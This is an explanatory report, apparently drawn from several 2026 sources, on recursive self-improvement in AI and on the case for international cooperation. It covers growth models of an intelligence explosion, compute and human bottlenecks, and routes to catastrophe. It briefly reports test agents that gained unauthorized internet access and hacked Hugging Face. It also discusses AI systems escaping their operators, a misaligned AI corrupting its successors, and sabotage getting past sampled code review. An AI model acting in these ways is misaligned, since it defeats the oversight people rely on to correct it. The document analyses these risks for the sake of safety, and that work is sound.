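# Catastrophic risk from self-improving AI agents and why it is treated as a global concern

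## What self-improving AI agents are and the argument in outline

Self-improving AI agents are AI systems that do some or all of the work of building better AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that develop some of the most capable AI models, already use agents in their own research. Some people fear that this practice will speed up until humans can no longer follow or correct it, and that the results will then affect every country, including those that had no part in the work. Some researchers, companies and governments take this possibility seriously enough to call for international cooperation. Others expect the acceleration to fade, or doubt that fast progress would lead to disaster. The argument has several steps, and someone can accept some of them without accepting the rest.

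### The basic terms

An AI agent pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as code and the internet, with little human direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a typical case. A routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of the company's training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's model, some text and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says such work normally takes two to three days.

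Fixing training jobs is a small part of automating AI research, which means having AI systems do some or all of the work of designing, training and testing AI models. In recursive self-improvement (RSI), the AI systems produced by this work build better ones, which in turn build better ones. Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, explained the word "recursive" in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026). A recursive procedure takes its own output as its next input. For example, one can list someone's ancestors by finding their parents, then their parents' parents, and so on. Zittrain added that somebody has to decide what counts as "better", and if each new AI also refines that standard, descendants a few generations later may look quite unlike the original system. He also took this as a sign of how hard it is to start such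 a process.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. RSI need not lead to one, since each generation might improve on the last by less and less. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, gave their interviewees a different definition, in which the process, past a certain point, sustains itself and no longer requires human intervention. Chan and colleagues' definition concerns only speed, so an explosion could begin while people were still directing the research.

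Loss of control is a state in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. Catastrophe is the most loosely defined of these terms. Chan and colleagues describe a range of catastrophic outcomes, the most extreme being the marginalization or extinction of humanity, but do not say how severe an outcome must be to count. AI systems can exceed their limits without causing a catastrophe. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing obtained unauthorized internet access and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Zittrain said that systems trained to stay within certain bounds had exceeded them in surprising ways. He also said that a catastrophe "requires a pretty high threshold of action", and that there is plenty to worry about short of one.

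### Three things that "self-improving" covers

In the weakest sense of self-improvement, which this report calls assistance, AI helps human researchers. According to Anthropic, between 2023 and 2025 this meant researchers asking a chatbot for a snippet of code and pasting it into a text editor.

Under delegation, AI does most of the research while people choose the questions and judge the answers. Anthropic reports an April 2026 experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People picked the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents then proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment.

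Full autonomy means that AI designs and trains its successors without people. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described an AI system that, when told to make a better version of itself, "just goes off and does that completely autonomously".

Researchers tend to see these as stages of one progression. Of the 25 whom Field and colleagues interviewed in August and September 2025, 17 described roughly this sequence, from faster coding to complete research cycles that AI runs by itself. One professor expected that at the last stage people would be the bottleneck and companies would "try to remove the humans, by all means". Anthropic's scenarios are similar. In one the trend stalls, in another the gains compound while people still set the direction, and in the last AI systems build their successors. The company thinks the evidence points to the compounding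 case for now. It thinks progress can speed up before AI is fully autonomous, because researchers who only set direction can each steer far more work than before.

Companies and writers disagree about which of these to call RSI. Anthropic reserves the term for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says it has not built one yet. A month earlier, in a report on Anthropic's research agenda, Axios used it for AI that merely helps speed up AI research. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it "very inclusively", for everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon fizzle out. According to the TechCrunch article *RSI is the new AGI* (2026), two startups have named themselves after recursion and many more have put RSI in their roadmaps.

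Ord and Anthropic agree on the facts but use the term "recursive self-improvement" differently, so the claim that it has begun is true in Ord's sense and false in Anthropic's. This is a problem for anyone who wants to regulate it. Krystal Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, addresses how to distinguish it from routine AI development.

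### From Good to the companies

The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later authors date to 1965 or 1966. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. The proviso is a warning, and people quote it as one, but Good wanted the machine built. His abstract opens by claiming that human survival depends on building it early. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century, in a passage that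 Vernor Vinge quoted in his essay *Technological Singularity*. That forecast was wrong, which is a reason to be wary of predicted dates in this field but only weak evidence against the mechanism Good described.

Ord credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with coining the term "recursive self-improvement" in 2001. Yudkowsky later described the idea in terms of investment, with the explosion occurring when effort spent on improving intelligence raises the return on further such effort. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) developed the argument that the consequences could transform the world. The idea had critics throughout. Field and colleagues cite François Chollet, who argued that diminishing returns and basic constraints would prevent runaway self-improvement.

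By 2026, the people writing about recursive self-improvement (RSI) included staff at the companies building AI. A December 2025 OpenAI post described RSI as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, according to Axios's *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, listed recursive improvement as one of four routes from human-level AI to systems more capable than large organizations of people. Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the paper with Chan and colleagues. These people see the work from inside, but they also have products to sell, and claiming that a product can nearly build itself makes it sound more impressive. Zittrain said that anyone with a firm timetable strikes him as "deluded or selling something", though he conceded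 that some of the most aggressive suppositions about AI from 10 or 15 years ago have come true.

### When the risk became an international matter

Scientists treated the risk as a global concern slightly before governments did. In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award in computer science, convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Beijing's Tsinghua University. The dialogues bring together researchers from China and the West. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), an account by one of the organizers, the participants warned that "coordinated global action" was critical to keep uncontrolled development of frontier AI from posing unacceptable risks to humanity. They also recommended red lines, meaning capabilities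 or conduct that states or companies agree to rule out. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it and all its copies down immediately. The text in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* adds that governments should cooperate to preserve the ability to carry out such shutdowns.

Governments followed on 1 November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK Government (2023) called the result a "world-first agreement" between the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories recognized a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether intended or not. They named unintended issues of control relating to "alignment with human intent"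 as one cause, and declared many AI risks "inherently international in nature". The declaration was substantial for a first joint statement, but vague. It does not address self-improvement or limit what anyone may build, and its signatories agreed only to share science and write their own national policies, which might differ.

Scientists meeting in Beijing in March 2024 drew up IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The first red line concerns self-improvement. They wrote that AI systems must not "be able to copy or improve" themselves unless a person explicitly gives both "approval and assistance", and they also counted creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities as a breach. The other red lines rule out undue power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious harm, and deception of designers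 or regulators about any of these.

Field and colleagues summarize the rule as a ban on AI that copies or improves itself without explicit human approval. This leaves out two parts of the scientists' wording. The scientists wrote "approval and assistance", so if a person orders an agent to build its successor and then gives no help, that breaks the rule in full but not in summary. They also wrote "be able to", which would cover a system that has the capability but has never used it. Delegated research in which people take part seems to be permitted, at least if the system could not do the same without them.

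The Beijing group's enforcement proposal started with national law. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds and adopt matching requirements. A country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. The organizers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, reports that senior Chinese officials responded enthusiastically when the scientists presented the proposal the next day, though this response did not commit them to it.

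### The argument in five steps

Drawn together from these writers, the case for treating self-improving AI as a problem for the whole world goes like this:

1. AI research can feed on itself. AI systems that do research add to the workforce that builds the next systems, and those do the research better and add to it again. Chan and colleagues think an explosion is possible on the evidence, which they call preliminary and sometimes mixed.
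2. The process could outrun oversight. As people do less of the research, they lose occasions to notice faults and eventually the expertise to fix them. Ord expects RSI to speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research and to public deliberation. He adds that a single AI with the wrong goals could deliberately corrupt every system that comes after it.
3. The damage would not stay in one country. AI systems that escape their operators' computers could keep running elsewhere. A virus that someone designs with AI would spread by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.
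4. Each country bears only part of the cost of its own risk-taking, and fears its rivals. Chan and colleagues point out that a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals who saw this coming might strike first.
5. So national rules alone leave a gap. A pause by one company, in Anthropic's view, would change who leads and not much else. A meaningful pause would take several well-resourced developers in several countries, each able to verify that the others had stopped.

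These steps do not all depend on one another. If Chollet is right that self-improvement will never greatly speed up AI research, people could still lose control of a model built at the ordinary pace. The attack on Hugging Face did not depend on any agent having built a successor. The argument would lose its urgency, though, because governments would have years to respond to each advance.

Zittrain reports that sceptics have a different objection to step 2. The argument defines a superintelligent system as one that can outwit people, so its premises may already contain its conclusion. Whether any computer could reach a kind of intelligence that people could not fathom is an open question. Zittrain himself thinks there might be ways to reverse course even after RSI arrives, but he worries that people would not want to use them, given what cheap superintelligence would offer. Chan and colleagues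 give the example of medical cures arriving years or decades early. A country that holds back would forgo such benefits.

Step 4 contains two separate reasons a country might take too much risk. The first is an externality, meaning that a decision harms people other than those who make it. Even a country with no rivals would take too much risk if foreigners suffered most of the harm. The second is fear of a rival. A country that expected to suffer all the harm itself might still race if it feared a rival's lead more than an accident. The two problems probably need different remedies. Holding states responsible for damage abroad would address the externality, but it would do little to reassure a government that believes its rival is cheating.

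### Two senses of "global"

"Global risk" can mean that the harm reaches everyone or that no single government can prevent it. The signatories at Bletchley inferred the second from the first when they said that the risks are international in nature "and so are best addressed through international cooperation". That inference needs a further premise about where the developers are.

If every developer capable of starting an intelligence explosion were under one state's law, that state could prevent the harm by domestic legislation, without a treaty or any other country's consent, even though the harm could be worldwide. Field and colleagues' definition of a frontier AI company lists five: xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. All five are American or have an American parent, so if that list were complete and stayed complete, the United States could prevent the harm alone. Conversely,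 an attack by AI agents on one country's hospitals might hurt nobody elsewhere, yet that country's government could be powerless to prevent it if the agents ran on servers abroad.

Anthropic's condition for a meaningful pause assumes that multiple countries have developers "at or near the frontier", and the effect of a ban in one country depends mostly on how near the foreign developers are. If they are a few months behind, the ban brings only a short delay, whereas a ten-year gap leaves time for many other measures. Even if only one country had such developers, other countries would still have a stake, because a government that can prevent a worldwide harm may choose not to. It would get much of the benefit of going ahead, while people in other countries, who have no vote there, would bear much of the risk.

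## How automated AI research could speed itself up

If better AI models add to the workforce that builds their successors, each generation can help produce the next. Progress speeds up only if each generation's contribution outweighs the growing difficulty of making further improvements. I. J. Good was certain that an intelligence explosion would follow, but in the equations economists now use to model this feedback loop, an explosion is only one possible outcome, and the feedback can also weaken over time.

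### Software before hardware

Chan and colleagues focus on software, meaning the data, algorithms, code and working methods used to make AI models. Software improvements can speed up research almost at once. If an agent finds a way to run a model with half the calculations, its developer can run twice as many copies on the chips it already owns. A better chip must be designed, manufactured and installed in a data centre, which usually takes years. Software has also been improving faster than hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year over six decades, while the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of three to six a year.

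Engineers have long used better chips to run better chip-design tools, a feedback loop in which the tools help with only part of the work. Chan and colleagues think AI research may differ because AI agents could take on a growing share of the whole process. Each software advance would then speed up a larger share of the research than the last one did.

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of a fully automated workforce from the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) it could generate. OpenAI's compute for running models can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced on average about 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies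 now employ. The number of tokens in a researcher's day could be ten times higher or lower, so the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million.

The estimate is generous in some respects. It assumes that expert-level AI systems would need about as much compute to run as current ones, but Genewein and colleagues point out that more advanced systems might need much more. It also counts all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, though part of that capacity now serves customers. Finally, it counts researchers without considering how good they are, and Chan and colleagues concede that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

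### A model of the feedback

To work out whether such a workforce would keep accelerating, Chan and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation, which goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones. A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side of the equation is the speed at which software improves. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers add to that speed. Doubling the workforce doubles the speed if λ is 1, but less than doubles it if λ is below 1, because some of the newcomers duplicate each other's work or wait for one another. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed workforce and β above zero, software keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

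When AI does all the research, the workforce is no longer fixed. Suppose A measures how efficiently a model runs. A developer that doubles A can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E rises in proportion to A, or E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = k^λ × A^(1−β+λ)

and dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

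Economists call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, the exponent on the right is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. If r is below 1, growth slows down, and if r is exactly 1, software grows by the same percentage each year.

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume the first doubling of A takes 4.5 months. Because λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. The table compares their case with a hypothetical one in which λ − β is −0.2 and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before.

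| Doubling of A | Months it takes, λ − β = 0.39 | Total months | Months it takes, λ − β = −0.2 | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 5.9 | 15.6 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 7.8 | 30.3 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 10.3 | 49.6 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 13.6 | 75.1 |

In the accelerating case, progress is more than ten times as fast after about 17 months, so five weeks bring as much progress as a year does today. In the fading case, progress slows but continues, and the same nine doublings take more than six years to make the software 512 times better.

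The 17-month figure depends on several choices. If software efficiency only triples each year, the low end of Genewein and colleagues' range, the first doubling takes 7.6 months and the tenfold speed-up arrives after about 29 months. The λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the workforce more than doubles the speed. Ord limits λ to at most 1 because researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way. Lowering λ to 1 and reducing β in proportion, which keeps r unchanged, lengthens the 17 months to about 23. Lowering λ to 1 but leaving β at 1.01 removes the acceleration altogether, though a new estimate with λ capped would presumably change β too.

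The calculation also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out the jump in the workforce, from thousands to perhaps millions, when AI takes over all the research. With λ = 1.40, the equation implies that a workforce a thousand times larger would make progress about 16,000 times faster, which is hard to believe. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have checked such models only against growth of a few percent a year, and that the models may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labour.

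It is also unsettled what A should measure. The step E = kA is easy to justify when A measures how efficiently AI systems run. If software progress makes the systems smarter rather than more efficient, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Ord says that mathematical models based on efficiency describe a "labour explosion", not the intelligence explosion itself. He still treats them as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

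### Diminishing returns and the estimates of r

In agriculture, drug development and computer hardware, maintaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers as the easier ideas were used up. The value of r depends on how this growing difficulty compares with the growth of the workforce. Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which draws on the history of computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates of r for these three fields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all of which imply accelerating progress.

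These estimates are very uncertain, however. Their 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and the first two include values at which the loop would fade. Ho and Whitfill think the whole debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and they want experiments to replace some of the historical guesswork.

Chan and colleagues discuss several ways the estimates could be off. The most serious for the explosion argument is that software and compute grew together throughout the period. Some software advances, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, bring large gains when a developer trains with a lot of compute and relatively small ones otherwise. If growing compute produced part of the progress that the estimates credit to researchers, then r is lower when compute is held constant, which is the case the model describes.

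Correcting other omissions would raise r. Most estimates cover only the first, largest stage of training and leave out later training and better tools for using a finished model. They also ignore the possibility that a smarter model adds more to research than its share of the headcount. The measure of labour could bias r in either direction, because Ho and Whitfill count people who have published papers in a field, which misses outsiders whose ideas helped and includes some who contributed little. On balance, the estimates make acceleration plausible, but a true value of 0.9 would not be shocking.

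### Compute for experiments

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. A company with 20 million AI researchers and the same chips as before would have very little experimental compute for each of them. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked how far thinking can replace experiments. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, a company short of compute can compensate with more thought, for instance by choosing its experiments better. If σ is below 1, extra thought adds less and less, and the available compute sets a ceiling on research effort.

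In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is above 1, an explosion still requires λ to exceed β. If σ is below 1, the condition is much harder to meet, because progress accelerates without limit only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. In that case, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They estimated σ from what companies bought. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024, and a company that can easily swap one for the other should respond by buying far more compute per researcher. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, they found a σ of 2.58, which suggests easy substitution. They then estimated σ again, this time assuming that what matters is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of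 its largest models. Those models keep growing, so each such experiment costs more every year. Under this assumption, the estimate fell to −0.10. Economic theory does not allow a negative σ, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

So the same data support opposite conclusions, and the data are poor. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant. They warn that if it changed much, the second estimate could be badly wrong, because they have in effect assumed that the number of frontier experiments never varied. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute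 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, which casts doubt on the one-third figure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the results on substitution inconclusive.

Even if there is a limit on the speed-up, it may be too high to be very reassuring. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a case where compute and labour are mild complements, with σ at about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress only about 30 times faster. Whitfill and Wu would not count this as an explosion, since they require growth that keeps accelerating. Chan and colleagues require only that years of progress fit into months, so 30 years of progress in one year would easily qualify.

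A commenter on that post objected that the ratio of labour to compute had already varied by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. Davidson found this compelling and shifted his view towards easier substitution between the two, which implies a higher ceiling. He added that the objection is weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments rather than raw compute.

Most of the dispute is therefore about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. More efficient algorithms do not settle this, since they reduce the compute needed for an experiment and for a full training run in the same proportion. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports research at the University of Chicago in which the improvements that helped most at large scale also took the most compute to find and validate. However, researchers can already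 extrapolate some results from very small models to large ones. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this skill makes a difference only if AI researchers keep getting better at it.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of how fixed compute could limit progress. If an algorithm helps only while there is enough training compute to exploit it, better algorithms raise capabilities for a while, but then capabilities stop improving until someone buys more chips. Against this, they argue that developers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they expected more compute every year and had no reason to look for others. Agents with a fixed stock of chips would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs.

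Data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues report that internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers already get around this by letting models generate attempts and learn from those that pass an automatic check. The same method suits much of AI research, because an agent can measure whether its change made training faster. It mostly does not suit biology, where answers can depend on slow and costly laboratory work.

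### Tasks that stay with people

The growth model assumes that AI does all the research. If people still have to do even a small part, that part can limit how fast research goes. Suppose the steps of research must be done one after another, the human steps take a tenth of the original time, and AI does the rest instantly. Research then goes ten times as fast as before, and adding more AI researchers would not speed it up further. If AI takes over some of the remaining human steps, so that people need only a twentieth of the original time, research can go up to twenty times as fast as it originally did.

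*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two effects of better technology: each unit of compute yields more AI research, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one cannot make up for a lack of another. Efficiency gains alone would therefore run into a limit, and whether that limit keeps rising depends on how quickly the human-only share shrinks. The paper leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments, so it can show that this one obstacle can be overcome, but not that an intelligence explosion would happen.

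In a model by Davidson, Halperin and others, which Chan and colleagues cite, sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could also, in principle, cause an explosion even if people still had to do some tasks. Nobody has good data on which tasks those would be.

Cunningham and colleagues think AI will be much better at some parts of model-building than at others, and that this will produce "growth spurts". Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI eliminates almost all the compute needed for the first but cannot improve the second. Total compute falls by almost half, which feels like a breakthrough while it is happening, and then progress stalls. Some processes also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

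A test by METR, a research organization that measures AI abilities, shows some sign of this. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their returns then fell much faster than the returns to spending on human labour, and roughly levelled off once spending reached the low thousands of dollars per run. METR put the cost of human labour at about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents seem to have found the easy improvements and then had trouble finding the rest. However, their results come from a single run on one problem, and a newer model might level off at a higher level of spending.

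### Slow steps and the time between rounds

Some steps in research take a long time however clever the researchers are. The most important appears to be the training run, which can last three months or more. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much this would slow progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that it need not, because better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient, so researchers could keep shortening them. Developers can also improve a finished model repeatedly without training a new one.

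Ord, who has looked at the mathematics of this most closely, argues that the usual equations go wrong by treating improvement as continuous and ignoring the "generation time", his term for the time it takes to go once around the loop. If the accelerating case in the table continued indefinitely, it would fit infinitely many doublings into about 19 months. Mathematicians call this a singularity, a point at which the modelled quantity becomes infinite. Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field expects this to happen, but he wants to know what it would take.

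A toy example that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 illustrates how automated AI research could speed itself up. Suppose chips double in speed every two years, and AI researchers who run on those chips design the next ones. After the first doubling the researchers think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. Infinitely many rounds fit into four years because their lengths shrink towards zero quickly enough to have a finite total. If every round took at least a week, at most 52 would fit into a year. Each would add a finite amount, so the total gain over the year would also be finite, however much each round added.

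If each round of AI improvement takes some minimum time, growth cannot reach a singularity, and Ord thinks such a minimum is highly likely. He thinks an explosion is still possible, because growth could be faster than exponential for a time. In a scenario he finds quite plausible, progress starts at its human pace, then the rounds shorten and the growth rate climbs as AI takes over more of the research. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth continues at a high but constant rate until software approaches some limit and levels off. He also points out that a simple tenfold speedup in research would be dangerous, because the world would get a decade of progress every year even if the growth curve kept its shape.

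His analysis exposes a weak point in the 17-month example. The third doubling of software quality takes 2.6 months, less than a three-month training run, and the ninth takes about two weeks. To keep that pace, each new model would have to be several times better than the last, most of the gains would have to come from changes that don't need a full training run, or training runs would have to get much shorter. Chan and colleagues mention the last two as possible workarounds and say it is unclear how far they can go. Their tenfold figure assumes that no such bottleneck appears.

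(Ord also uses the letter r, but for the whole exponent on A, 1 + λ − β. With Chan and colleagues' numbers both versions come to about 1.39, because β is so close to 1. For other values they differ, though both exceed 1 under the same condition.)

### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Full automation has not arrived, so a more immediate concern is how strong the loop is now. Cunningham and colleagues look for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI speeds up its own progress without any additional people or chips. Suppose a developer makes its training algorithms 1% more efficient. Its next model is somewhat more capable, the more capable model adds to the research effort, and the extra effort yields further efficiency. If the further gain is larger than 1%, the acceleration sustains itself. Written as a condition:

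(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%. For the first, Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. They assume that both triple each year, so the factor is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and the third factor is about 6.5. The second factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive.

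Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with a rough estimate for Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside the company's first coding agent. Studies had not conclusively shown then that AI sped up engineers at all. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop falls short of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the true value even lower.

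The two percentages make this finding look firmer than it is. The same paper lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year when later stages of training are included. Replacing the threefold figure with this one, and changing nothing else, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the loop would already exceed. Other adjustments have the opposite effect. If Claude doubles productivity instead of quadrupling it, the gain is only about 4% per point. OpenAI also says that the share of its research compute going to coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. This suggests that research effort is now growing much faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold.

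An average over 16 points also hides the trend. The early points may have added almost nothing to research and the latest ones much more. The relevant figure is the value of the next point. Cunningham and colleagues believe the feedback is strengthening and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues take the evidence as a sign that newer systems are approaching the threshold.

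Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or exclude an explosion, because the outcome depends on how the feedback behaves at capability levels that nobody has reached. A loop that crosses the threshold this year could weaken next year if compute runs short, and one that falls below it could cross later if agents learned to do the steps that now need people, or if AI companies used their growing revenue to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic loop to work more slowly than the software one, but it would relieve the compute shortage that software-only models hold fixed.

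Cunningham and colleagues also consider an acceleration confined to what they call narrow capabilities. To keep the loop going, AI systems need to be good at improving algorithms, a task whose results a computer can check quickly, but not at running a business or a hospital. Software, mathematics and parts of chemistry could then advance quickly while other fields moved slowly. The researchers think this is more likely in the near term than a general acceleration, though a narrow system might find an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, and the other fields could then speed up too.

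## How self-improvement could lead to catastrophe

Chan and colleagues describe three ways an intelligence explosion could lead to catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities could arrive before society can defend against them, people could lose control of the AI systems, or one group could become too powerful for anyone to restrain.

Each route has several steps, and evidence for one step is not evidence for the rest. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, ask for separate arguments about the initial failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the failure to recover. They also distinguish three outcomes that other writers tend to conflate. Extinction means everyone dies. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but can never restore a viable civilization. Permanent disempowerment means humanity loses any real say over its future, possibly while living in comfort.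 Extinction is the hardest to argue for, because people live in many places and circumstances, and anyone arguing for it has to explain why none of them would survive.

### Capabilities that arrive before the defences

Suppose AI research speeds up and a model becomes able to help design a dangerous virus years before anyone expected. AI could speed up the design of a vaccine too, but the virus would spread by itself while people still had to make the vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient.

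If those steps take ten months and AI cannot shorten them, the consequences depend on how fast AI is improving. At ten times today's pace, models would improve as much during the vaccination campaign as they now do in more than eight years, and the country may face a second, quite different threat before it has dealt with the first.

Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence to be less mismatched in computer security, where both are mostly digital and could move at the speed of AI. But defenders would still have to get changes through their own organizations, which takes time. The order of discoveries also matters, since a model that is good at biology might arrive before reliable safeguards against its misuse. In an explosion, governments would have less time to agree that nobody should develop a certain technology.

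The weakest step in this chain is the one from a design to a working weapon, because someone has to make the virus in a laboratory and find out whether it works. Chan and colleagues accept more generally that even superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because experiments take time, specialized materials need supply chains, and regulators need to give approval. Anthropic made the same concession in its June 2026 post on self-improvement, writing that "more intelligence can't learn what a drug does over decades of use" (quoted in Conitzer 2026, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*). The company expected such bottlenecks to still set the pace of change for most people.

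In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because organizations, laws and working habits change slowly. If they are right, a sudden advance in a laboratory would still take years to transform hospitals, courts or power grids, and people could correct mistakes along the way.

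This is a good argument against expecting an explosion to remake the whole economy within months. It is less reassuring about threats that develop faster than defences, because institutions that take years to adopt AI may also take years to adopt protection against it. Attackers don't need a regulator's approval or a whole industry to change its habits. Bioterrorists still face the serious obstacle of needing a laboratory, but hackers do not. AI may also become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics and hacking, long before it does so in general. Chan and colleagues think this would give society more time to respond, though presumably not to AI-enabled hacking.

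Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also mainly about adoption by society at large. AI companies use new models in their own research before releasing them, so people could lose control of a model inside the company before any hospital or power company has adopted it.

### More research than people can check

Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes a week to the code it uses to train models, and its reviewers have just enough time to read them all. AI agents then raise the output to 10,000 changes a week. If the number of reviewers and the time they spend on each change stay the same, they still read only 1,000, a tenth of the total.

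The reviewers could choose that tenth at random. If a flaw appeared independently in 20 changes, they would have about an 88% chance of reading at least one of them, though they would still have to recognize the flaw. If it appeared in only one change, they would have a 10% chance of reading that change. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to catch recurring flaws, but it would probably miss a single act of sabotage.

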